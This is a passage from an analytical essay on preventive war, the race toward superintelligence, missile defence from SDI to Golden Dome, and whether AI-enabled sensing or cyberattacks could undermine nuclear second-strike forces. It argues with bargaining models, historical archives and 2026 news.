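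A state may give up far less through sabotage than through war. An operation with an even chance of delaying the rival by one period saves the state 0.18q, or about 0.025 when q is 14 per cent. That is a twentieth of the 0.5 the state gives up by going to war, but the operation is still worthwhile if the state loses less than it saves, counting the risk of discovery and retaliation. Deniability helps because a victim that is unsure who did the damage will find it harder to retaliate. A state might therefore interfere with a rival's programme repeatedly without ever seriously considering war.

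Low-level conflict may even prevent a larger one. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, describe a model by the political scientist Schram in which a declining state harasses its rival to slow the power shift, so it no longer needs to fight a war. In their own model, a rising state keeps trade barriers that cost it money, because a smaller market is less worth fighting over. In both cases, the states accept waste because war would be worse.

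Sabotage could seem sensible to each side and still leave both worse off. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China and finds that each does best by sabotaging the other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons" or the option of a first strike to the model makes the contest less stable. These results follow from the payoffs Root chose and are little evidence of what either government intends.

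Defensive preparation does not always remove the motive for war either. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival for ever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In the example, if the extra missiles and submarines cost 0.08 per period, they cost 0.8 in total, which makes war cheaper even if they work perfectly.

### When nobody can see the programme

Fearon and Powell mostly treat a power shift as something that happens to two states, as when one economy grows faster than the other. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government chooses to make. If rivals can see the investment, they can threaten to attack before it shifts the balance of power, so a sensible government will not start and peace prevails. If they can't see it, a government may be tempted to build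 in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

A guest post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva models the problem as a game in which a rising state chooses whether to build, and a declining state chooses whether to attack or wait without knowing which the rising state has chosen. If the declining state were sure that its rival was not building, it would never attack, so the rival could build safely. But building would be pointless if the declining state were sure of it, because it would always attack. Neither side can therefore settle on one option, and each has to be unpredictable.

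Using numbers from the earlier example, suppose the declining state loses 0.5 by attacking and 3.6 by letting a real programme finish. It is indifferent between attacking and waiting when the chance that its rival is building is 0.5/3.6, or 14 per cent. In equilibrium the rising state builds 14 per cent of the time, and the declining state sometimes attacks. Because the declining state can't tell whether its rival is building, 86 per cent of its attacks hit a state that was building nothing. If it lost only 0.25 by attacking, the rising state would build about 7 per cent of the time and 93 per cent of attacks would be mistakes. A smaller loss from attacking deters more programmes, so a larger share of the attacks are mistakes.

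The guest post suggests weapons inspections as a remedy. Inspections make it more expensive to build a weapon in secret, and if building it would cost more than it is worth, a promise not to build it becomes believable. Inspections are hard to use for AI because they could expose secrets and because private companies will keep improving their models whatever their government promises.

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but it is less certain that the theory explains that war. David Lake, a political scientist whose own account they dispute, welcomed the model in a reply on Duck of Minerva. But Washington Monthly quotes his objection that being able to build a rational model of a preventive war "does not make it the right model". The magazine also asks why the same reasoning would not justify attacking Iran. Debs and Monteiro answer that a strike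 on Iran would cost too much, but this is hard to reconcile with the Iraq war, which involved years of occupation. The theory explains very little if the costs can be chosen afterwards to fit whichever country was attacked.

### States with several minds

Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker, which real governments are not. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer its harms, which lowers c for the leaders. Powell also describes wars that happen because domestic factions cannot trust each other to share power. A faction that expects to lose influence may prefer a foreign war that the country as a whole would be better off avoiding.

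Leaders may also give the distant future less weight than their state's long-term interests would call for. In the example, believing that the shift is about 7 per cent likely would justify war if δ is 0.95, but even a certain shift would not if δ is 0.5. A president who expects to leave office soon may let a successor deal with the problem, while a ruler who expects to govern for decades has more reason to act.

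The example also assumes that both states think the new capability is equally likely to arrive. In practice the rising state may know that its programme is going badly and underestimate how much the programme frightens others. If the declining state puts q at 10 per cent, it will accept peace only if it receives at least 0.86 of the good this period. If the rising state thinks its rival puts q at 5 per cent, it will offer 0.68. The two could then fight although a deal was available, because the commitment problem makes a large concession necessary and poor information stops the rising state from making it.

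Better information about a rival can make war more likely. Powell observes that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more certain of his aims and more certain that it could not accommodate him. A state that confirms its worst suspicions about a rival's AI programme may likewise become readier to attack. *War Is in the Error Term* makes the broader criticism that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. Many pairs of states may meet them without fighting, and whether a particular pair goes to war may be close to random.

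### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman use this kind of reasoning to argue against the proposal that the United States should race to build superintelligence. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both premises for the sake of argument, but reply that China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence and have reason to stop it before it succeeded. Advocates have given them grounds for worry, as when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in 2024 for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

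Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them. Its rivals might not recognise the importance of superintelligence, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to either. It might keep its progress secret, but the energy use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to hide. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the race would have to be so close that nobody had time for safety. If China could steal the technology, the United States would lose its lead, and if it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack. Concentrating the project in a few secure sites to prevent theft would also make it easier to destroy.

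The argument exposes an inconsistency in some of the case for racing, but it proves less about war. Katzke and Futerman concede that full-scale American retaliation would be as bad for an attacker as American superintelligence, so their argument relies on the attacker believing that it could keep the conflict limited. The attacker would also have to believe that a limited attack could do enough damage to matter. Racing also takes less confidence in superintelligence to justify than war does. A 5 per cent chance that superintelligence will bring dominance could be enough to justify a research programme, which mainly costs money, but it is well short of the 14 per cent that would justify war in the example. A rival that also put the chance at 5 per cent could respond by building its own system or by sabotage.

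Whether the two states could agree not to race depends on what each expects to gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman describe a "trust dilemma", in which each state would hold back if it were confident that the other would too, because they think the winner would also risk war, losing control of the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Root's simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by working against the other, whatever the other does. But when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, cooperation becomes possible in that model too. Root and Katzke and Futerman disagree mostly about how much these shared dangers reduce the value of winning.

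*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and judges commitment problems the more important. Burdette and Demelash find war to preserve a monopoly on AGI relatively more likely than war to prevent one. The model suggests that this is because a state with AGI starts out stronger and so gives up less by fighting. If such a state had a 90 per cent chance of winning now and expected it to fall to 50 per cent once its rival caught up, a belief of about 6 per cent would be enough to justify war, even though the shift is the same size as before and the other numbers are unchanged.

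## Missile defence: why a shield that does not exist can provoke

A missile shield that is too small to stop a full nuclear attack can still stop retaliation by a country that has already lost most of its warheads. Suppose country B has 1,000 warheads and country A has a shield that can stop 100 of them. If B fires first, 900 warheads get through, more than enough to destroy A. If A fires first and destroys 90 per cent of B's force, B has 100 warheads left, and the shield can stop them all. Since the shield helps A mainly if A attacks first, B's planners will tend to see it as part of a first strike, whatever A's leaders say about it.

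In 1983, American intelligence analysts applied this reasoning to Soviet defences. They thought Moscow would have little confidence in its defences against a full American attack, but would value them against American retaliation weakened by a Soviet first strike. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig's 2017 study of Soviet archives, quotes their estimate.

B could respond by building more warheads. Without the shield, 100 of B's warheads would survive A's first strike and reach A. To get 100 through the shield, B needs 200 to survive, so it has to double its force to 2,000 if A can still destroy 90 per cent. A surprise attack by B would then land 1,900 warheads on A, compared with 1,000 before the shield. B could instead keep its original 1,000 and hide them better, so that A could destroy only 80 per cent. That would restore B's ability to retaliate without making A worse off than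 it was before the shield. Either response takes years, so B has to begin while the shield is still a plan.

The smaller a country's nuclear force, the more a rival's missile shield weakens its deterrent. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and a defender who needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. The attacker needs about 800 missiles to reduce a force of 400 to that minimum, and about 2,400 to do the same to a force of 800. If the attacker also has a shield that can stop 100 missiles, the defender needs 200 survivors. The attacker then needs about 400 missiles against the smaller force, a reduction of a half, and about 1,600 against the larger one, a reduction of a third. A defender with only 200 missiles would be at the minimum before any attack.

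These sums assume a shield that works perfectly up to its limit. If it missed one warhead in twenty, five of B's 100 would get through on average, and each could destroy much of a city. A would also have to trust that its first strike and its shield, both untested in a real nuclear war, would work on the same day. Cautious planners in B would still not count on either failing.

The effect also depends on what the shield protects. Schelling points out that an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb is discouraging, but that a defence guaranteeing the survival of much of the American retaliatory force might be enough to deter an attack. A defence around missile silos makes retaliation more certain without weakening the rival's ability to retaliate against cities. Interceptors in orbit are harder to limit to protecting silos, because they would fire at missiles just after launch, before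 anyone could be sure where the missiles were going.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling also explains how a shield could cause a war that neither side wants. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot in self-defence, and that fear is a reason to shoot first.

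A formula shows how much suspicion it takes. Let p be the chance that A gives to an attack by B. A suffers damage f if it strikes first and B only retaliates, s if B strikes while A waits, and m if both strike at once. A's expected damage is pm + (1 − p)f if it attacks and ps if it waits. Schelling states the condition in terms of payoffs, but in terms of damage, attacking is better when

p > f/(f + s − m).

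Suppose that s is 100, m is 60 and f is 20. A should then attack only if it thinks the chance that B will attack is above 20/60, or one third. A shield that can stop much of a weakened reply might cut f to 5 but leave s at 100, because it does little against a full attack. The threshold would fall to 5/45, or one ninth. A would then have reason to attack if it put the chance between one ninth and one third, which would not have justified an attack before.

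B has no shield, so its threshold is still one third. Suppose each side knows there is a 15 per cent chance that the other will attack without good reason, perhaps because of an accident or a misread radar. Before A has the shield, neither side attacks deliberately. Once A has it, 15 per cent is above A's threshold, so A prefers to attack. B can work this out and now expects an attack almost for certain, so B prefers to strike first too, even though its own weapons and aims have not changed.

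Schelling asked whether small fears would feed on each other and grow. He found that they do not if both sides calculate rationally. Below a threshold, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the original risk, and above it, both sides attack. In his example the threshold is 50 per cent, so a 20 per cent risk of irrational attack on each side grows no further, but raising it to 80 per cent on one side makes both attack. He could produce a gradual spiral only by assuming that people become more likely to shoot as they become more frightened. Real leaders in a crisis probably calculate and panic at the same time, so neither a sudden jump nor a gradual spiral can be ruled out.

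An unbuilt shield has not yet reduced f, so B's motive today is preventive. B can foresee a crisis in which A's threshold will be one ninth, and may try to stop the shield from being built or make sure beforehand that enough of its own missiles would get through.

An excellent shield might make A less inclined to strike first than a mediocre one would. If it also cut s to 40 and m to 30, A's threshold would return to one third, because waiting would be less dangerous. But B would have lost most of its ability to hurt A, no matter who fired first. B would worry less that A might strike first in a crisis, but it would have more reason to stop A from finishing the shield.

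Analysts at RAND later used a similar comparison to judge whole arsenals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited. They found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time, but warned that cutting the number of weapons might reduce stability unless the remaining ones were better protected. Kent and Thaler (1990) added missile defences to the analysis in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*. They concluded that a nationwide defence against the other superpower's missiles generally erodes first-strike stability, but that a thinner defence, able to stop an accidental launch or a third country's few missiles, might not. They judged that the first phase of the planned American defence would exceed this safe level.

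Schelling's analysis also implies that a state may gain by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise. He compares rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against ballistic missiles, so that neither would have to fear losing its ability to retaliate.

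### What Moscow believed about Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored lasers and other weapons for destroying Soviet missiles in flight, many of them to be based in space. Critics called it Star Wars. SDI never produced a working shield, and it is the best-documented case of a rival responding to a shield that did not exist.

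Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. The United States was also making its missiles better at destroying Soviet forces, and was about to station missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets at very short notice. Podvig writes that Moscow saw all this as a coordinated attempt to change the balance.

Soviet planning changed much more slowly than Soviet speeches did. Podvig relies heavily on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. They include the agenda for the third quarter of 1983 of the commission that oversaw military industry. None of the roughly twenty meetings listed concerned Reagan's plan. A panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov later concluded that even prototypes of lasers and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers knew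 the difficulties from experience, because their own laser programme for missile defence had failed to reach the required performance and ended in 1978.

Despite this scepticism, the Soviet response was large, because weapons designers saw a chance to get money for their own projects. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two collections of research programmes. D-20 covered defences on the ground, including new systems for Moscow and a weapon that would protect missile silos by hitting incoming warheads with metal rods. SK-1000 covered defences in space and ways to attack American satellites, including space mines. The government wanted the technology to be ready by 1995 in case it needed a shield of its own, but it did not commit to deploying any of it. Most of the projects were older than SDI, and SK-1000 even included the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry probably grouped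 them to make their funding more secure.

Skif, one of these projects, shows how quickly the leadership changed its mind. Soviet designers had been working on this laser weapon for attacking satellites from orbit since 1976, but they had no laser suitable for use in space. In 1985 the government ordered them to launch a mock-up as early as 1986. By the time it was ready, Soviet leaders were trying to negotiate limits on weapons in space, and a test would have embarrassed them. Officials cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests, and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved the launch only at the last moment. The spacecraft took off on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. All work on its successor had stopped by September.

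By then the Soviet government had found a cheaper response. In October 1986, two days after a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American shield. The military and industry presented their proposals in July 1987. Missiles with faster-burning engines would give the defences less time to fire, and spinning them would stop a laser from heating one spot. Decoys and manoeuvring warheads would make interception harder later in the flight. One proposed heavy missile would have had eight second stages, which would separate early and give the defences many targets. Other weapons would attack the shield's satellites directly. Podvig (2013) reports a Soviet estimate that technical countermeasures would cost at most 5 per cent as much as a Soviet version of SDI.

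The Soviet Union never carried out most of these plans. The missile countermeasures were contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and it never deployed them. It did test an anti-satellite interceptor in 1990 and brought another anti-satellite system into service in 1991, which Russia retired two years later. Podvig argues that the contingency plans mattered because they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their arsenal while SDI continued.

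Until then, SDI had blocked arms control. The Soviet Union had walked out of talks in 1983 over the American missiles in Europe, and Podvig thinks SDI most likely made it harder to resume them. In Reykjavik the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit the programme. In 1987 Moscow stopped insisting on such limits, and the two countries then signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles.

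SDI did not lead to an attack, and nothing in Podvig's account suggests that Soviet leaders considered one. They responded with research, plans for countermeasures and several years of diplomatic deadlock. The bargaining model helps to explain why: a state that can cheaply offset most of an expected loss of power gains little by going to war to prevent it. The Soviet Union also had time. Velikhov's panel expected no prototypes until more than a decade after Reagan's speech, and the Soviet government took about four years to become confident that it could cope. A faster or less familiar technology might give a rival less time to learn that its fears are exaggerated.

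### Did the programme help end the Cold War?

Some American writers, including Peter Schweizer in his 1994 book *Victory*, credit SDI with a Soviet defeat. They argue that Soviet leaders realised their economy could not sustain a technological race with the United States, so they had to make concessions. If that is right, a shield that was never built did a great deal of good by frightening a rival.

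The Reykjavik summit is the best evidence for this view, since Gorbachev appeared willing to give up a great deal for limits on SDI. Podvig instead argues that Gorbachev wanted to reduce nuclear arsenals but could not win support at home, because the Soviet defence industry insisted that cuts were impossible while SDI continued. The industry also wanted to build a Soviet equivalent. On this account, when Gorbachev asked Reagan to limit SDI, he was in effect asking for help restraining his own weapons makers.

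The timing also counts against the idea that SDI forced Soviet concessions. Moscow agreed to the missile treaty after it had stopped worrying about the shield. The cost of military programmes became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, after the leadership had made its main decisions about SDI. Podvig thinks the Soviet response is unlikely to have measurably strained the economy, since most of it consisted of old projects and paper studies.

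Kataev's papers come from only one part of the Soviet bureaucracy, and are a better record of what officials planned than of what Gorbachev feared. A modest version of the rival view could still be true. Podvig accepts that the danger of a continuing nuclear build-up drove Gorbachev to negotiate, and the prospect of an arms race in space may well have made that danger seem greater. But the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union or forced it to negotiate fits the documents poorly.

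The Soviet Union responded to SDI by starting several projects to build missiles that could defeat a shield. Podvig therefore also rejects the related argument that doubts about missiles getting through would persuade Moscow to stop investing in them. He argues that if the arms talks had failed, the new missiles and the anti-satellite weapons would have made the nuclear balance less stable, whether or not SDI worked.

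### Leaving the treaty, and Russia's new weapons

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which he said prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. This left Russia free to keep such missiles and to design a new one.

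The United States activated its new missile defence in 2004. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, the system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which even a moderately large attack would overwhelm. Suppose Russia had 150 warheads left after a first strike and the United States fired four interceptors at each one it tried to stop. The 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads, and the other 139 would arrive. The existing system is therefore little threat to Russia's ability to retaliate. Russian officials have long been more concerned that, without a treaty, nothing limits what the United States might add to it.

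In March 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons, among them the Sarmat missile and the Poseidon underwater drone, and presented them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. This explanation suited him because he wanted to blame Washington for an arms race. Sarmat was also meant to replace an ageing Soviet missile. Soha's *Tên lửa đạn đạo liên lục địa Sarmat*, a Vietnamese news report from November 2026, notes that Russia has extended the service lives of its liquid-fuelled missiles by more than twenty years, which makes them riskier to operate. Geist and Lohn suggest another motive, the fear that the United States would learn to track Russia's mobile launchers. All three explanations could be partly true, so Sarmat is weak evidence of what missile defence alone can provoke.

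Soha lists a successful Sarmat flight in April 2022, an explosion in the silo in September 2024, another failure in November 2025, and a second success on 12 May 2026. After that test, the commander of Russia's missile forces told Putin that the missile could enter service from the end of the year. In November 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, published satellite images of activity around a silo near Uzhur in Siberia. The institute wrote only that the missile "may have begun to enter service", though Defence24 headlined its report *Satellite images leave no doubt. Russia is deploying Sarmat missiles* (2026). Murdoch (2026), in *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures*, reports that the missile's reliability is still in question.

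Poseidon, first seen in the 2015 broadcast as Status-6, avoids missile defences by travelling under water. In October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had run one under nuclear power. Poseidon would take so long to reach the American coast that missiles and bombers would have plenty of time to launch, so it is a poor weapon for a surprise attack on them.

Poseidon and Sarmat are both responses to the same shield, but Poseidon is less provocative by Schelling's standards. He thought a weapon that could hurt only people, and not the other side's striking force, was "profoundly defensive" because its owner would gain nothing by using it first. Poseidon comes close to this description, although it could also damage submarine bases, and an autonomous nuclear weapon brings dangers of its own. Sarmat can carry up to ten warheads and sits in a fixed silo. It could do great damage to American forces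 if Russia fired first, and Russia might lose it by waiting, so Russia would have a reason to fire it early in a crisis.

Russia's Avangard glide weapon began as an answer to SDI, a shield that was never built. In 1987 Soviet designers proposed Albatros, a missile whose warhead would glide through the atmosphere to avoid the defences that SDI might produce. They tested the glider twice in 1990, after the leadership had cancelled the missile. Russia tested the glider again in 2004, this time in response to Bush's missile defence, and put Avangard into service in 2019. American officials now cite missiles that, like Avangard, can evade existing defences as a reason to build a better shield.

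### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump ordered the new shield, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. His order called for defences against missiles from every kind of enemy, including Russia and China, and for space-based interceptors. That May, he said it would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years.

Little of Golden Dome exists yet. The 44 interceptors on the ground were already in place when Trump ordered it, and the space interceptors are still at an early stage. The Space Force has chosen twelve companies to compete to develop them, with up to $3.2 billion available. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that companies passed ground tests of components in August 2026 and that flight tests will begin in 2027. On 1 December, The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых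 компонентов системы ПРО*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest to write software for controlling the interceptors, and another two from work on launching them from spacecraft.

The official plan has become less ambitious. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said its priority was to stop an attack by a smaller hostile state or a "coercive decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on American leaders. The programme is supposed to connect existing defences for this purpose by 2028 and add newer technology, such as lasers and better sensors, by 2035.

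Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion on the shield over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, estimated that everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, about $720 billion of this would pay for a fleet of 7,800 satellites, which could engage ten long-range missiles launched at almost the same time. The fleet has to be so large because a satellite must be close to a missile during the three to five minutes when the missile's engines burn, and most satellites would be over the wrong part of the world. The satellites would also wear out in five years.

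This works out at $72 billion for each missile the fleet could engage. If those ten missiles were Sarmats with ten warheads each, the fleet would stop 100 warheads, the same number as the imaginary shield at the start of this section. Launching more missiles at once would cost Russia far less than stopping them would cost the United States, much as Soviet planners in 1987 expected to defeat SDI cheaply. The CBO said that even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, reject the whole project on both grounds.

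Guetlein says the CBO is not estimating what he is building. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that he has also said the space interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. Congress gave the interceptors $5.6 billion in 2025, but the Republican leader in the Senate said in September 2026 that the next large payment for Golden Dome was unlikely to pass. Democrats, who have questioned the programme's cost and the need for it, take control of Congress in January.

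A smaller Golden Dome should worry Russia less. A defence of American leaders could also make a crisis safer, because a president who expected to survive a surprise attack would feel less pressure to order retaliation within minutes. But a country hit by a successful first strike could launch only a small retaliation, which a shield designed for small attacks could help stop. The problem is greater for China, whose nuclear force is smaller than Russia's. Kent and Thaler thought a safe level of defence might exist, but a rival has to believe that the United States will stop there.

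Secrecy makes the programme harder for rivals to assess. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon forbade officials to talk about the programme. The Pentagon later refused to brief the CBO, whose analysts had to work from the text of Trump's order. Planners in Moscow and Beijing are at least as poorly informed, and they have more reason than the CBO to assume that the United States will build everything the order describes.

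### How Russia and China have reacted

Their public objections do concern the larger version. On 20 May 2026 Putin and President Xi Jinping issued a joint statement in Beijing, which Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* quotes at length. They called Golden Dome an "unlimited" global system and "an obvious threat to strategic stability". They objected in particular to plans to destroy missiles "before they are launched", and also criticised preparations for strikes to "decapitate and disarm the enemy". This follows the shield arithmetic, in which the danger comes from combining a defence with a first strike. The statement is also useful propaganda, since both governments have an interest in making an American programme look aggressive.

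Particular deployments are harder to link to Golden Dome. Russia was testing Sarmat years before Trump's order, and China was already expanding its nuclear force and improving its ability to fire during an attack. Golden Dome cannot have caused those decisions, though it may encourage both countries to continue or go further. Missile submarines, mobile launchers and additional warheads would also help them against other American weapons, so it may be unclear whether future purchases are a response to Golden Dome.

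The diplomatic effects resemble those of the 1980s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia and China blame Washington, while American critics of the treaty argued that the United States needed freedom to respond to China's build-up. Missile defence is therefore one obstacle to arms control among several. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026) that Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The report mentions no limits on Golden Dome or on the weapons meant to defeat it.

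## Which AI capabilities could threaten retaliation, and could they work?

For most of the nuclear age, states protected their missiles by hiding them or putting them in hardened silos. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that the computer revolution has weakened both methods, because weapons have become accurate enough to destroy hardened targets and remote sensing has become much better at finding hidden ones. AI could further threaten retaliation by helping an attacker find mobile launchers, find submarines, disrupt the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the few missiles that survive a first strike. Russia, China and the United States each spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher, so an attacker would probably need more than one of these capabilities at once.

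Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, assessed all four in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They expect nuclear deterrence to survive unless AI advances extremely fast. Pimpale (2026) is more worried, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

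### Mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide under netting or in tunnels and move between hiding places. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI can search this material much faster than people can, and photographs of the launchers China has paraded through Beijing can be used to train the software.

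In most published models, an attacker doesn't need to know exactly where a launcher is because it bombards the whole area where the launcher might be. If satellites lose sight of a launcher for 20 minutes and it can drive at 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead covers 50 square kilometres, the attacker needs about 25 warheads for this launcher and 2,500 for a hundred like it. If the gap in tracking shrinks to ten minutes, the area falls to a quarter and the attacker needs only about 630 warheads for all hundred. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so a modest improvement in tracking could make an impossible attack conceivable. The defender could offset much of this improvement with faster trucks. At 90 kilometres an hour, the attacker would need about 1,400 warheads for the hundred launchers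 even with the ten-minute gap.

Shortening the gaps takes more satellites as well as better software. According to Pimpale, the United States plans a constellation of satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud, but will not launch the first until 2028. A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation argues that pessimists have played down gaps of tens of minutes, during which a launcher can move tens of kilometres unseen. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li studied an earlier American plan for radar satellites and found that fairly simple Chinese countermeasures might defeat it. But Li did not think the launchers were sure to survive, because the American arsenal was so large.

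Defenders can cover roads with netting, dig tunnels and build decoy trucks. If each of 100 launchers has four convincing decoys, the attacker has to deal with 500 vehicles. The defender could also attack the satellites during a war, though attacking them beforehand would be very provocative.

None of this helps launchers that stay at their bases. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where an attacker already knows to look. Tracking them becomes important once they have dispersed in a crisis. A government that fears a surprise attack could keep more of them on the road all the time, but this is expensive and makes accidents more likely.

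### Submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for sound, and modern submarines make very little of it. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines have occasionally collided because they are so hard to detect. AI might pick out a faint engine noise that a human operator would miss. It could also combine sonar with other clues, such as the small disturbance a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, or the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Combining data from different instruments is called sensor fusion. Once a submarine had been found, underwater drones might follow it.

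Forecasts disagree about whether missile submarines will be able to stay hidden. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looked ahead to the 2050s, warned that avoiding detection might become impossible for them. A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggested that the oceans might become transparent as early as the 2030s. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examines AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced sonar, and concludes that a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely. Sanchez expects only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, to improve detection, and only gradually.

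Pimpale is more confident that satellites could find submarines. Radar could look for wakes, and lasers might detect submarines as deep as 200 metres. But the wakes are visible only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and Pimpale concedes that neither could follow a submarine continuously. If satellites became cheaper, a country could buy more of them, but these physical limits would remain. Sanchez's assessment is therefore more convincing for known sensors. It is less reliable as a forecast for several decades, because AI might help to invent a method of detection that nobody has thought of.

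Countries are already building larger undersea sensor networks. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a Chinese system with five layers, from the seabed to space, that is meant to cover the western Pacific. Such a network could threaten American submarines and protect Chinese ones. Stefanick argues that new sensors will mostly help defenders, because they are easier to install and maintain near home than off a distant enemy's coast. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in defended waters close to shore, where these sensors could detect the American attack submarines sent to hunt them. The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. American missile submarines are quieter and have tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean to hide in. Stefanick expects all three fleets to remain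 able to retaliate for at least 20 years.

Defenders can also jam sensors or broadcast recordings of submarines to create false targets. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake. Winter-Levy estimates that each submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every one at sea. But in peacetime most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines on patrol, and those in port are easy to find.

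### Command networks

An attacker could prevent retaliation without destroying every weapon if it could stop the order to fire from reaching those that survive. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network. It is also the hardest threat to assess, because governments keep the network's defences and flaws secret. Even if an attack only delayed retaliation, it could give the attacker time to destroy more launchers.

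The attacker would probably have to break into the defender's network beforehand and remain undetected. A defender that discovered the intrusion could easily take it for the first stage of a nuclear attack. Testing the software on the real network would carry the same risk. The attacker could build a copy of the network to practise on, but the copy would be only as accurate as its spies' information.

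Defenders run several separate networks on different software, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, so destroying the government in London would not necessarily prevent retaliation. Russia's Perimetr system serves a similar purpose.

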